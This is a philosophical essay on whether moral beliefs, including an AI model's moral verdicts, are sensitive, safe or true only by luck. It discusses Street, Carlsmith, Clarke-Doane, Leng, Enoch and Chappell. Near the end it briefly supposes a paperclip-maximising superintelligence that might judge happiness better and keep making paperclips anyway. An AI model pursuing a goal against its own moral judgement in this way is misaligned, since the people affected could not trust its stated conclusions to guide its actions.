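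Necessary truths cause trouble for the definition of sensitivity. On the standard account of such conditionals, which David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A holds in no possible world, nothing can count against the conditional, so it is trivially true. When P is a necessary truth, it follows that

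not-P □→ not-B(P)

is true for any method whatever. But so is not-P □→ B(P). If 19 × 103 had not been 1957, the calculator would not have shown 1957, and it also would have.

A calculator that shows 1957 in reply to every question passes the test when someone asks it for 19 × 103, because the correct answer could not have been different. The results for moral principles are no more useful. If pain is necessarily bad, the anti-pain program's premise passes automatically, while the pro-pain program's premise fails because it is false and the program contains it anyway. If pain is necessarily good, the results are reversed. When we apply the test to basic principles, it only separates the true ones from the false ones, and we would have to know which were true before we could use it.

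According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the sensitivity condition can't explain what makes mathematical or logical beliefs knowledge, which is a reason to prefer a condition that can. Anyone who uses sensitivity against a moral principle needs a way to suppose that the principle is false without getting a trivial result.

### Supposing that the principle is false

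One proposal is to consider what is conceivable instead of what is possible. Sharon Street writes that "as a purely conceptual matter" the normative truth might be anything. A Chicago doctor in 1961 and a member of the committee that wrote the AMA's code both understood what "wrong" means, and each could make sense of the other's belief. So perhaps we can imagine that silence is permissible, even if it could not have been, and ask what the model would have said then.

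Clarke-Doane objects that this sort of worry would arise for beliefs about restaurants too. Some philosophers argue that nothing exists except elementary particles in various arrangements. They may well be mistaken, but we can understand their view, so we can conceive of every particle being exactly where it is although no restaurants exist. In that case, George, who eats at the Diner, would still believe that it was a restaurant. Yet nobody concludes that his actual belief is a mystery or that he should give it up.

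Some philosophers instead change the logic by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that a conditional about an impossible situation, or *counterpossible*, can be false. This has some appeal, because "if 7 had been even, it would have been divisible by 2" sounds true, while "if 7 had been even, Paris would have been in Spain" sounds false. With this logic, a critic can claim non-trivially that if pain had been good, the programmer would still have typed a minus sign. Clarke-Doane's *Debunking Arguments* quotes the philosopher Michael Ruse, who imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective morality. Ruse says the people in both would think and act in exactly the same ways.

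Clarke-Doane replies that nearly every belief in a necessary truth would fail this test. If atoms in the shape of a chair had failed to make up a chair, people would still have believed they were sitting on chairs. Field thought people would have had the same mathematical beliefs even if the mathematical truths had been different. A calculator seems to be in the same position, since its voltages would still have followed the laws of physics and produced 1957 even if the correct product had been different.

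A critic could answer that we have other reasons to trust a calculator, such as checking its answers by counting rows of pebbles. That is true, but then the problem with the moral verdict is that we lack such reasons, rather than that it fails the test.

Parfit used a version of the test in the third volume of *On What Matters*. His test is to imagine that a true belief is false, keep its causes the same, and ask whether people would still have held it. He worried that if evolution had produced our moral beliefs, we would have had them "whether or not they were true", so he wanted to show that evolution was not their source.

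Chappell thinks no moral belief can pass this test if, as Parfit accepted, moral facts cause nothing. A difference in whether the belief was true would then change no natural event, so people would have held it anyway, whether it came from evolution, a religious upbringing or forty years of careful philosophy. Parfit answered that we don't know enough about the other possible causes of moral beliefs to assume that they would all have been unrelated to the truth. Chappell asks what natural cause could be suitably related to a fact that causes nothing if evolution is not.

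It is hard to see how Parfit could answer that question. A model that weighs every argument about lying to patients and a model that consults a random number would both fail his test, so the test can't help anyone choose between them. A critic of realism might accept this result and conclude that all beliefs about causally inert facts are equally bad. But she would need a reason to accept such a strict test, which also rules out beliefs that most people think are justified. As Schechter points out, someone who believes that she is not a brain in a vat receiving false experiences would believe the same thing if she were one.

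### Leng on lions and numbers

In *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle*, Leng doubts that we can imagine the facts of arithmetic being different while everything that shaped our beliefs about them stays the same. She thinks something similar holds in ethics.

She criticizes an argument in which Clarke-Doane imagined that 1 + 1 is 0. An early human who sees one lion go behind bush A and another go behind bush B runs away if she believes that 1 + 1 = 2, but stays and gets eaten if she believes that 1 + 1 = 0. Clarke-Doane argued that believing that 1 + 1 = 2 would have been useful even if this had been false of the numbers, because there would still have been two lions, and that evolution would therefore have given people the same arithmetical beliefs.

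Leng replies that nothing could count as the numbers unless it obeyed *Hume's Principle*:

The number of Fs = the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs pair off one to one.

This principle, together with the usual definitions of 0, 1, 2 and +, connects arithmetic to the lions:

1. Exactly one lion is behind bush A, so the number of lions there is 1. The same goes for bush B.
2. No lion is behind both bushes, so by logic alone there are exactly two lions behind one bush or the other.
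3. The number of those lions is therefore 2, and 1 + 1 = 2.

Anyone who supposes that 1 + 1 = 0 must also suppose that one lion and another lion make no lions. An early human who believed that 1 + 1 = 2 would then have run from nothing, so the belief would not have been useful. Insofar as we can imagine the facts being different, people's beliefs would have been different too. The same reasoning applies to the calculator. If 19 × 103 had been 1959, then 19 rows of 103 pebbles would have contained 1959 pebbles, and engineers would have wanted a machine that showed 1959.

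The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, like Edward Nelson, denies that every whole number has a successor, although the full version of Hume's Principle implies that every one does. Leng answers that a weaker version, which doesn't imply that there are infinitely many numbers, is enough for the lions.

Ethics has no counterpart to Hume's Principle, because people can fully understand moral concepts and still disagree about any proposed rule linking moral facts to natural ones. But Leng thinks supervenience can partly take its place. She follows the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that anyone who uses moral concepts properly accepts that two worlds with the same natural features have the same moral features. If so, we can't coherently imagine the moral facts being different while all the natural facts stay the same. And if some natural facts were different, we can't assume that people would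 have evolved the same moral beliefs, or that a model would have learned from the same text.

This may seem to prove too much, because the Chicago doctor and the AMA committee member could agree about every natural fact and still disagree about silence, and surely each can imagine that the other is right. Leng agrees, but says that the committee member is then imagining that the moral facts are different from how she *takes* them to be, whereas sensitivity is about what would have happened if they had been different from how they *are*. If silence really is wrong, it is wrong in every world with the same natural facts as ours. The committee member can imagine being mistaken about this without imagining a world with those natural facts in which silence is permissible.

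The philosopher Matthew Bedke thinks that debunkers should care about the possibility of being mistaken. If it turned out that water is not H₂O, we would have to explain why chemists have so much evidence that it is. But Bedke thinks that if it turned out that pain is not bad, our current explanation of why people believe it is bad would still work. He calls such beliefs *oblivious* to the facts. Leng replies that the complaint is now that the truth of these beliefs would be an unexplained coincidence, rather than that the beliefs would not vary with the facts. She is sympathetic to the idea that this coincidence is what really bothers people about debunking arguments.

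She also admits a weakness in her own argument. Supervenience implies that if the moral facts had been different, some natural fact would have been different too, but it doesn't imply which one. For all it implies, children's lives might have been worthless if a distant particle had been spinning the other way, and that difference in spin would not have affected human evolution. She answers that realists have views about what makes lives matter. If children matter partly because they can suffer and make choices, a world in which they didn't matter would be wildly different from ours. Similarly, a world in which it was morally fine for doctors to take patients' decisions from them might be one in which people had no wish to run their own lives, and those people would have written very different books about medicine.

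Leng's defence is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of moral belief that is in dispute. A supporter of the pro-pain program could say that pain would have failed to be good only if it had felt completely different, in which case programmers would have written different code. The defence makes it harder to attack moral beliefs as insensitive to the moral facts, but it doesn't give the nurse a reason to prefer one program to the other.

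### Safety

A belief is *safe* if the same method could not easily have produced a false belief on the same or a similar question. To test for safety, we only have to consider what could easily have happened, so we don't have to imagine that a necessary truth is false, as we do with sensitivity.

Someone could easily have been wrong about a question if the fact could easily have been different while her belief stayed the same, or if her belief could easily have been different while the fact stayed the same. If basic moral truths are necessary, only her belief could have been different. Parfit imagines a hypnotist who flips a coin to decide whether to make someone believe that incest between siblings is wrong. Whatever the truth about incest is, the coin could easily have landed the other way, so her belief is unsafe. Unlike Parfit's truth-switching test, a test for safety can distinguish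 this belief from one that a person reached by careful thought and would have reached on any other day.

Similar questions matter because an unreliable method can still get one question right. Clarke‐Doane and Baras describe someone whose rules for working out tips are generally bad but happen to give the correct answer, $2.00, for 20 percent of $9.98. The rules will give that answer every time, but her belief is unsafe because they would have given her a wrong answer for a slightly different bill. In another of their examples, Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime, then learns that it was stuck on "prime" for its last ten answers. All ten numbers were prime, but he could easily have typed in one that wasn't, and the computer would have called it prime too. A model that judged everything doctors do to be wrong would have the same fault, even when it was right about the lie.

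Clarke-Doane and Baras use sensitivity and safety to defend moral beliefs against debunking arguments. Their principle, *Modal Security*, is that if evidence undermines a belief, it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. Evidence *undermines* a belief if it takes away our justification for the belief without being evidence that the belief is false. Suppose a woman learns that she holds a belief only because she took a pill that unpredictably gives people either that belief or the opposite one. This undermines her belief by showing that she could easily have believed the opposite. Clarke-Doane and Baras think that clear cases of undermining generally work like this.

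If Modal Security is true, learning that moral facts play no part in explaining our moral beliefs does not undermine those beliefs, because it doesn't suggest that either the basic moral facts or our beliefs could easily have been different. Debunkers often say that evolution was bound to give us some of the moral beliefs we have. Clarke-Doane points out that this would help the realist, because a belief that people were bound to have is safe if it is a necessary truth. He similarly concludes that if Modal Security is true, there could not be a problem about mathematics of the kind that he and others trace back to Benacerraf.

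### How easily a model could have answered differently

Suppose the model's principle about taking decisions away from people is necessarily true. Whether its verdict is safe then depends on how easily the model could have given a different one.

Several things could easily have been different. Training usually starts from random numbers and uses the text in a partly random order. The company could have included a few more old medical textbooks or hired different people to rate the answers. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, and the user could have worded her question differently. If a small change like these would have turned "wrong" into "permissible", the verdict is unsafe even if it is true. Nokhiz and colleagues found contradictions when they reframed moral questions for small models, which is evidence of this kind of instability.

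By the standard of Modal Security, a reader has a reason to stop relying on a model's verdict if she learns that the model would have reversed it had she said she was a doctor. Learning only that nothing but text, ratings and electricity went into the verdict doesn't give her such a reason.

Engineers can retrain the model from different random numbers or reword the question a hundred times, but this tests only whether the verdict is stable. The pro-pain program is completely stable, and a model whose medical training came only from the Chicago doctors of 1961 might produce a defense of silence however the question was worded. A stable verdict on a matter of necessary truth is safe if it is true, but these tests can't establish that it is true.

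The result also depends on how we describe the method. With the random choice of words turned off, one model will almost always give the same answer to the same prompt. The answer could hardly have been different if the method is "asking this model this exact question", but it easily could have been if the method is "asking some language model or other". Philosophers have no agreed way of deciding which description is correct. Clarke‐Doane and Baras admit that we can always describe the method behind our moral beliefs in a way that makes them unsafe, or in a way that makes them safe if they are true. A hospital at least has a practical reason to choose a description in between, such as "asking this model the sorts of questions our staff ask, in the words they would use".

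Lack of safety does not always remove justification, either. In another example from Clarke‐Doane and Baras, a mad scientist rolls a die and will put a woman's brain in a vat unless the die lands on six, which it does. When she later learns how close she came to being deceived about having hands, she has no reason to doubt that she has them. Likewise, a hospital might learn that the company that trained its model nearly used much worse data. This isn't a reason to distrust the model if the hospital has good evidence about the data the company did use.

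### Safe, sensitive and still accidental

Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue that Modal Security can't protect moral beliefs. Someone asked how they know that their belief that promises create obligations is safe might naturally answer that promises necessarily create obligations and that people could not easily have thought otherwise. But the first part of this answer is itself a moral belief. If learning that moral facts explain none of our moral beliefs undermines that belief, it also undermines the belief in its safety. A debunker can therefore accept that undermining evidence always takes away our justification for thinking that a belief is safe or sensitive, and say that her evidence does this.

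To exclude her argument, the principle would have to be strengthened to require positive evidence that the belief is *not* safe or not sensitive. Korman and Locke use an example to show that this requirement is too demanding. Abe tells Norma that worms are insects. She doesn't know whether to trust Abe, so she asks Ben, who says that Abe is reliable, and she believes Abe. Then Cas, whom she has excellent reason to trust, tells her that Ben can't be trusted. Norma has no evidence that Abe is unreliable, but she should stop believing that worms are insects because she no longer has any reason to think that he is reliable.

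A hospital would be in Norma's position if it trusted a model's moral verdicts because of a consultant's report and then discovered that the consultant wrote such reports without testing anything. So evidence can undermine a verdict just by taking away our reason to think the verdict is safe. The debunker still has to argue that the causal inertness of moral facts has this effect, but Modal Security can't rule it out in advance.

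Other critics think that a belief can be sensitive and safe but still true by accident. Suppose a company owns both of the pain programs and has an old, firm rule of installing whichever comes first in the alphabet, so it installs the anti-pain program. If pain is necessarily bad, the program's premise is trivially sensitive. It also seems safe, because the company was never going to break its rule or rename its programs. But the alphabet has nothing to do with pain, and the patients seem just lucky that "anti" comes before "pro".

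Clarke-Doane and Baras could reply that the premise is not safe, because the company could easily have used the same rule to choose between a program that favours cruelty and one that favours kindness. They say something similar about a more extreme case, in which Aya relies on a computer to identify prime numbers and then gets evidence that it has been producing its answers at random. By stipulation, the computer gives the same correct answers in every possible world. Some philosophers think this evidence undermines her beliefs, even though they could not have been false. Clarke-Doane and Baras answer that trusting a random number generator is an unsafe method in general. They also doubt that the case makes sense, since a generator that could not have produced any other numbers would not really be random.

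The second reply doesn't work against the company case, because the company's rule is easy to imagine. We can also suppose that the company will only ever have to choose between these two moral programs. The critics' point doesn't depend on such odd cases, though. *Debunking Epistemic Achievement and Undermining Defeat* (2022) argues that Modal Security is false if knowledge is a kind of achievement, a success that comes from the knower's ability. Evidence could then undermine a belief by suggesting that its truth was not due to ability, without giving any reason to doubt that the belief was safe or sensitive. Schechter also thinks that a satisfying account of our moral reliability can't just explain why we hold certain beliefs and then add that they are true.

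Clarke-Doane and Baras can still insist that the company's method was "choosing moral principles by the alphabet", which is a bad method even if the company uses it only once. But the program's own method is to apply its premise about pain, and assuming that pain is bad, that method never goes wrong about pain. If we prefer the description that mentions the alphabet, it is probably because we have already noticed that the alphabet has no connection with pain. In that case, we distrust the company's choice because the connection is missing, and calling the choice unsafe only restates that.

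## Would a correct moral system be correct only by luck?

If pain is bad, the company that chose its nursing program by the alphabet has the right one, but only because "anti" comes before "pro". The philosopher Sharon Street argues that if moral realism is true, we are all in much the same position, because causes unrelated to the moral facts shaped what people value. It would therefore be a coincidence if people valued the right things. An AI system that learned its values from people would then be right only if those people had been lucky.

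### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, begins with natural selection. A creature that saw danger as a reason to run towards it would soon have died, and one that attacked its own young would have left few descendants. Creatures that protected their offspring and returned favours did better. Street thinks that people inherit simple inclinations, some of which chimpanzees seem to share, and that moral judgements grow out of these rather than being inherited whole. If humans had evolved more as lions did, men might often have felt that they ought to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not have resented it.

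A realist has to say whether these evolutionary pressures had any relation to the moral truth. If they had none, Street argues, forming moral judgements under their influence was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but nobody should expect it to. The realist may answer that people also reason about their values, which is like having a compass and doing a little steering. Street agrees that reasoning has changed people's values a great deal. But people test some moral judgements by relying on others, so if most of their judgements were wrong to begin with, their reasoning was probably unreliable too.

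The realist might instead say that there was a relation, most obviously that our ancestors survived better because they could recognise moral truths. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis and that there is a better one. Someone who feels that she ought to return a favour is more likely to get another, whether or not she really ought to return it. Like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, the feeling links a situation to a useful response. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't need any independent moral truths. A non-naturalist has to reject the realist's hypothesis anyway, since moral facts that cause nothing can't have helped anyone to survive.

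Street admits that some of her evolutionary claims are speculative, but the argument doesn't really depend on them. For example, a medical student in Chicago in 1961 learned from her teachers that kindness required silence. If moral facts cause nothing, they didn't influence her, her teachers or anyone who taught her teachers.

Street concludes that we should give up realism and keep most of our moral judgements. On her own view, moral facts depend on people's attitudes, so it is no surprise that the two are related. Clarke-Doane doubts that the argument could support this conclusion. If we learn that the man who told us about a new species of bird is a pathological liar, we stop believing in the species rather than conclude that facts about birds depend on what people think. In *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, Bhogal states the conclusion as a reason to reject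 the combination of non-naturalist realism and the claim that our moral beliefs match the moral truths, which leaves open which of the two we should give up.

### The moral lottery

In later work, Street compares the realist to a woman who insists that she has won the New York Lottery, although her only reason for thinking so is that she entered it. There are countless coherent moral systems, and different causes could have led us to accept any of them. The realist thinks that hers is correct, but if asked why, she can only repeat that it is. A man who thought that nothing mattered except counting blades of grass could defend his moral system in the same way.

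Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, calculates that if *n* people all disagree with one another, and none has any special reason to think she is the one who is right, each has at most a 1 in *n* chance of being right. With a thousand rival moral systems, that chance is at most 0.1 percent.

The odds therefore depend on which rivals we count. Hopster (2019) argues that Street's challenge depends on the "reference class" of judgements that we could have accepted. If the class includes everything that anyone could coherently value, almost all of those values are very different from ours, but if it includes only what an intelligent social species was likely to value, they may be quite similar to ours. Hopster concludes that the puzzle can be effective against particular realist views but doesn't threaten realism in general. But a smaller class doesn't necessarily improve the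 realist's chances. If every social species is likely to value loyalty, that explains why they agree about it, but they could still all be wrong.

Dogramaci has a different objection. Two moral systems compete only if the people who hold them mean the same thing by words such as "wrong". He isn't sure that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed about whether it was "permissible" to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice, because they may have had different concepts. He finds attractive a theory of meaning on which, within certain limits, people's beliefs have whatever contents would make as many of them as possible true. Communities with very different values might then all have correct moral systems, each about a different thing.

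This reply is more convincing for the Aztecs than for the doctors. The Chicago doctors and the people who wrote the AMA's code spoke the same language and worked in the same profession, so it is hard to believe they meant different things by "wrong". The reply also creates a problem for many realists. Schechter defines robust moral realism partly by the claim that people's moral beliefs could have been largely false, and a realist who accepts a theory of meaning that rules this out gives up much of what he is defending. And even if a nurse's two programs are each right about their own kind of goodness, the nurse still has to decide whether to give the drug. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) likewise treats the underlying problem with rival communities as one about action, not about whether their words express truths.

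### Rosie and the envelope

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the worry about luck with a robot called Rosie, whose goal is to maximise whatever is named in a sealed envelope. Rosie wakes up in a computer simulation, and its creator, Eccentric Ed, explains that the envelope is on his desk, outside the simulation. Nobody has opened it or knows what process determined its contents. Ed chose Rosie's intuitions about the contents separately, by phoning Angela Merkel and asking what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel said helium, so Rosie has a strong sense that she ought to make as much helium as possible. In a hundred simulated years, Ed will open the envelope and tell her how well she did.

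Carlsmith thinks that Rosie should expect to do badly, because what Merkel associates with apple pie is no evidence about what is in the envelope. Rosie could make her intuitions more coherent, but that would only make her produce helium more consistently. She could ignore them and rely on logic alone, but she wouldn't learn much about the envelope that way either. Carlsmith argues that if non-naturalist realists are right, we are all in Rosie's position, because on their view moral facts have never influenced anything that influenced us.

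He then changes the story to see what would help her:

- **The envelope could not have contained anything else.** Realists say something similar about basic moral principles. But Rosie still has no idea what the envelope does contain.
- **Rosie could not have had different intuitions.** Perhaps the simulation works only if its robots like helium. If she is wrong about the envelope, this just means that she was bound to be wrong.
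- **Both of these are true, and the envelope does say helium.** Rosie's belief is now safe and trivially sensitive. Carlsmith still thinks that she is lucky in some deeper sense, because she had no reason to expect to be right.
- **A witch is involved.** She throws a dart at the periodic table and it lands on helium. She writes "helium" in the envelope and also makes Merkel associate helium with apple pie. If Rosie knows this, her intuition is excellent evidence.

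In the story with the witch, the contents of the envelope still have no effect on Rosie. But the dart affects both the contents and her intuition, just as Bob's intention affected both his trip to the cinema and his friend's belief that he would go. So Rosie's problem in the original story is that nothing connects the envelope with her intuition, not just that the envelope doesn't influence her.

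Ed's story can also take away a justification that Rosie had before she heard it. Suppose she knows that the envelope names one of the 118 elements, and before Ed speaks she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a witch matched her intuition to it. Without a witch, she considers all the elements equally likely, both for the envelope and for her intuition. Her confidence in helium should then be

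0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/118 ≈ 0.504.

When Ed tells her that there was no witch, it should fall to 1/118, which is less than 1 percent. Carlsmith similarly allows that people may have been justified in trusting their moral intuitions before they learned where those intuitions came from.

He thinks the non-naturalist's position is worse than Rosie's in one respect, since Rosie at least knows that her envelope exists. Another robot, Robby, believes there is an envelope in a parallel world that nobody can reach, but only because of what reminded Merkel of strawberry jam. Robby should doubt that the envelope exists.

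A realist might object that helium is a poor comparison, because anyone who has had a toothache seems to understand *why* pain is bad, whereas Rosie only has a feeling about a piece of paper. The two cases do differ in this way as Carlsmith describes them. But Ed could presumably have built Rosie so that the value of helium seemed as obvious to her as the badness of pain seems to us, and she would still have learned nothing about the envelope.

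### The billionth digit of pi

Another of Carlsmith's examples is closer to a calculator. Suppose someone has an intuition that the billionth digit of pi is 9, but only because 9 is the digit that reminds Merkel of apple pie. The billionth digit could not have been different, and no chance process selected it. But if the person hasn't calculated it or looked it up, they should be about 10 percent confident that it is 9.

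Bayes' theorem gives the effect of new evidence on her confidence. If D is the claim that the digit is 9 and E is the evidence, then

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / [P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | not-D) × P(not-D)].

Merkel's associations have nothing to do with pi, so the intuition is equally likely whether or not the digit is 9. If its probability is 0.3 in either case, the calculation is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.1.

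Her confidence stays at 10 percent. Replacing 0.3 with any other probability above zero would give the same result.

Now suppose that she runs a program which gives the right digit 99.9 percent of the time, and that its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. If the digit is 9, the program shows 9 with probability 0.999. If the digit is something else, the program makes an error with probability 0.001, and one in nine of those errors is a 9. So if the program shows 9, her confidence should be

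(0.999 × 0.1) / (0.999 × 0.1 + (0.001/9) × 0.9) = 0.0999 / 0.1 = 0.999.

The program's output raises her confidence from 10 percent to 99.9 percent, although pi had no more causal effect on the program than on Merkel. The output is evidence because the program is far more likely to show 9 if the digit is 9 than if it isn't. Like the calculator, it is reliable because it follows a rule that mathematicians have proved correct. One simple rule is to add up the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 and so on, though real programs use much faster methods.

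A user can test how reliably the program gives the digits of pi by asking for digits in many other places and comparing its answers with those of an independent program. This doesn't require imagining that pi might have been different. The right digit changes from place to place, and the program's answers change with it. Merkel's associations would match the digits only about one time in ten.

The same test applies to moral verdicts. Suppose a reader is 60 percent confident that the doctor's lie is wrong, and a model tells her that it is. If the model was more likely to say so if the lie is wrong than if it isn't, her confidence should rise, even if wrongness causes nothing. If the model was equally likely to say so either way, she should remain 60 percent confident. It is hard to find a reason to think that the model is like the program, because nobody has proved that the model's method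 leads to moral truths.

### Enoch's third factor

The witch's dart is a simple example of a *third-factor explanation*, which explains why beliefs match facts by pointing to something connected to both, even though neither explains the other. The philosopher David Enoch offers one for moral beliefs in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Natural selection gave people values that tended to help them survive and reproduce. Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. So natural selection pushed people's values in roughly the right direction, even though moral facts did not influence the process.

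Bhogal (2023), in *What's the coincidence in debunking?*, illustrates this kind of reply with a parent who believes that she should feed her child. Feeding the child helps it survive, which explains why natural selection produced the belief and can also explain why the belief is true.

Other philosophers have chosen different factors. David Copp suggests that the true moral norms are those that help societies meet their needs, and Knut Skarsaune appeals to the claim that pleasure is usually good.

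Andreas Mogensen objects that such explanations only move the coincidence to another place. They explain why people's beliefs match the moral truth by assuming that natural selection favoured something good, which now seems to be a coincidence itself. Rosie could similarly say that her intuitions are accurate because the thing that reminds Merkel of apple pie is also the thing named in the envelope. That would explain her accuracy if it were true, but it gives her no reason to expect that it is true.

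Enoch accepts that his explanation leaves something miraculous, and that this makes realism somewhat less plausible. He thinks this loss of plausibility is acceptable, because one coincidence is better than many. He has a point. If someone has twenty moral beliefs, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a million. If they all follow from the claim that survival is good, and that claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is at least 50 percent.

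However, we can't use Enoch's explanation to work out the chance that survival is good. The witch wrote what is in the envelope, so someone who knew what she did could use Rosie's intuitions to find out what is written there. But nothing in nature made the basic moral truths what they are, so a realist already has to know that survival is good to know that the third factor is connected with goodness.

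Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid this problem by arguing that realists have one tenable answer to Street if a certain moral claim is true and another if it is false. Either way, he concludes, Street's dilemma adds nothing to the epistemic worries that realists already had. But Rosie could also say that she is accurate if the envelope names helium and mistaken if it doesn't. She would be correct, but Ed's story would still have removed her reason for making helium.

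Enoch also explains little about disputed questions, even if survival is good. The Chicago doctors and the people who wrote the AMA's code all wanted patients to do well, as we would expect of a species that cares for its sick. They disagreed about whether doing well included knowing the truth. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Rosie. If the answer in the envelope is oxygen, an intuition in favour of helium is close in a way, but thinking harder about helium won't lead her to oxygen.

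Mogensen does not fully agree with Street. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (2014), he argues that the most prominent debunking arguments fail, including those that rely on the point that natural selection did not favour *true* moral beliefs. He thinks a better argument is that our moral outlook reflects arbitrary features of our ancestry. Whales have horizontal tails because their ancestors were land mammals, but sharks swim perfectly well with vertical ones. Similarly, we might have had different moral views if our ancestors had been different.

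### Whether perception does any better

Enoch uses a moral belief to defend moral beliefs, which looks circular. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) thinks this is a general problem about our most basic ways of forming beliefs. An optician who tests whether people can see accurately has to rely on sight to read the results. Anyone who argues that the future will be like the past, because it always has been, is relying on the past as a guide to the future. Perhaps circularity shouldn't stop us from trusting our moral intuitions if it doesn't stop us from trusting our eyes.

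Carlsmith replies that once we trust our eyes, we can learn a lot about why they work. Light bounces off a lion and enters the eye, the retina sends signals to the brain, and an animal that sees the lion is more likely to escape. Rosie can't explain her intuitions about helium this way. Even if she assumes they are right, she learns from Ed that nothing connected them with the envelope.

Berker doubts that a story of this kind is worth anything. He imagines finding a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history. Halfway through, it describes how people carefully checked all such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones. He thinks this gives us no reason to trust the book, because the description might be as unreliable as the rest of it.

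Carlsmith answers by imagining a second book. According to its own text, it is one of thousands that a king's monkey produced by jumping up and down on some pens, but it happens to be completely accurate. If we had some initial reason to trust each book, the second would give us a reason to stop trusting it, even if Berker is right that the first book's description of its own reliability gives us no reason to trust it. Our beliefs about how our vision works resemble the first book, and Rosie's beliefs about her intuitions resemble the second.

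Carlsmith's comparison explains how perception and Rosie's intuitions can differ even if nobody can prove, without circularity, that perception is reliable. It also suggests that readers have little extra reason to trust an AI system because it reports that its training gave it sound moral judgement, but good reason to distrust it if it correctly reports that its makers chose its moral principles at random.

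Chappell illustrates the point about circularity with a different comparison, to someone who thinks that every sunrise makes it *less* likely that the sun will rise tomorrow. If we tell her that her predictions have always failed, she will take this as a sign that they are about to succeed. We can't argue her out of her view without relying on methods she rejects, but hardly anyone loses confidence in ordinary predictions as a result. Chappell asks why the possibility of coherent but bizarre moral views should make us any less confident in ordinary moral views.

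If we assume that the past is a guide to the future, we can say that animals that learned from experience tended to survive because their expectations were often true, and true expectations helped them find food. On Street's account, by contrast, moral beliefs helped our ancestors whether or not those beliefs were true.

### Lucky to have a good mind

Chappell thinks a realist can rely on their own moral beliefs when answering Street. He suggests first considering an alien species we know nothing about. We shouldn't assume that its moral views are good. But suppose we learn that these aliens live in groups, gain a great deal from cooperating and spend years raising their young. It would then be no coincidence if they valued friendship and sympathy, which we think are good. We can reason about humans in the same way.

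Street says that this only asserts that we were lucky. She wants an explanation of how we know about a subject that relies on the subject's general nature, without assuming particular claims about it. For instance, physical objects by their nature have effects, so even before we decide which objects there are, we can see how creatures might be able to detect them. Non-naturalists can't explain moral knowledge in that way. Chappell replies that they don't have to, because they can reasonably be more confident that gratuitous torture is wrong than that knowledge requires this kind of explanation.

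Chappell responds to Street's lottery analogy by arguing that no machine drew the moral truth. Carlsmith designed his pi example partly to answer this argument. No machine drew the billionth digit of pi either, but someone who is 90 percent confident that it is 9 because of an intuition is still unreasonable. Chappell could reply that there are exactly ten possible digits and no apparent reason to favour any of them, whereas "pain is bad" and "pain is good" don't look equally likely.

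Bayes' theorem supports part of what each of them says. If an intuition is equally likely whatever the truth is, having it shouldn't change how confident someone is. If a woman should be 99 percent confident that pain is bad before she considers her intuitions, learning where they came from gives her no reason to become less confident. Street therefore needs more than the origin of the intuitions to reach her conclusion. She also needs the claim that all moral systems start out about equally likely. But the woman can't use her intuitions to justify starting at 99 percent, and someone who started at 1 percent would have no reason to move either. Carlsmith suspects that people who report such a high starting confidence have already counted their intuitions as evidence. Chappell thinks that some starting points are simply more rational than others.

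Chappell therefore distinguishes being lucky to have a rational mind from having a mind that gets something right by luck. Suppose a woman narrowly escaped growing up in a cult that taught its members to expect the opposite of whatever had happened before. She is lucky that she reasons well, but her prediction that the sun will rise isn't a lucky guess. Chappell says realists have to admit only to the first kind of luck. They could easily have ended up with worse moral beliefs, but that doesn't make their actual beliefs unreliable.

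The distinction is a good one, and it also applies to machines. Suppose a factory makes a thousand calculators and only one of them works. Whoever buys that one is lucky, but its answers are not right by luck. A model with mostly true moral premises could likewise reach the right verdicts because of how it reasons, even if its makers were lucky to give it those premises.

However, the buyer can't use the distinction to tell whether she has the working calculator. If the envelope does say helium, Rosie can also say that she was lucky to get the right kind of mind, and that a mind like hers reliably judges correctly about helium. She would be right, but she still shouldn't bet on it. A calculator buyer can check the calculator by counting pebbles. Chappell accepts that there is no such neutral test for moral views, and that all we can do is make our beliefs fit together as plausibly as possible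 and hope we began in a good place.

### If moral facts explained moral beliefs

Carlsmith thinks that a non-naturalist would do better to claim that moral facts help to *explain* our moral beliefs, even if they don't cause those beliefs. Mathematics seems to provide an example of this kind of explanation. There is no largest prime number, and it is natural to say that mathematicians believe this because it is true. The product of all the primes on any finite list, plus 1, can't be divided exactly by any prime on the list, so there must be a prime that isn't on the list. This argument shows why there is no largest prime, and a person who follows it will believe the conclusion. Perhaps people also believe that pain is bad partly because it is bad.

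This would give realists the kind of connection that Rosie lacks, but it would also commit them to claims about what people and other thinkers will come to believe. We would expect intelligent aliens to discover that there is no largest prime. If moral facts explain moral beliefs in a similar way, we might also expect aliens who eat their babies to realise eventually that this is wrong. Carlsmith asks whether an AI system trained to maximise helium would reason its way to maximising happiness instead, and he doubts that a superintelligent AI built to make paperclips would come to see that happiness is better.

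Such a machine's sincere moral verdicts would be better evidence than its behavior, because it might conclude that happiness is better and still go on making paperclips. If machines with very different starting points kept reaching the same moral conclusions, without all having copied them from human writing, that would support the realist's claim. Disagreement among the machines wouldn't count against a realist who doesn't predict this convergence, but she also can't explain why anyone's moral beliefs are true.

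### Which objections keep their force

Schechter, who is tempted by non-naturalist realism, divides the epistemic objections to it into five groups and thinks most of them are weak.

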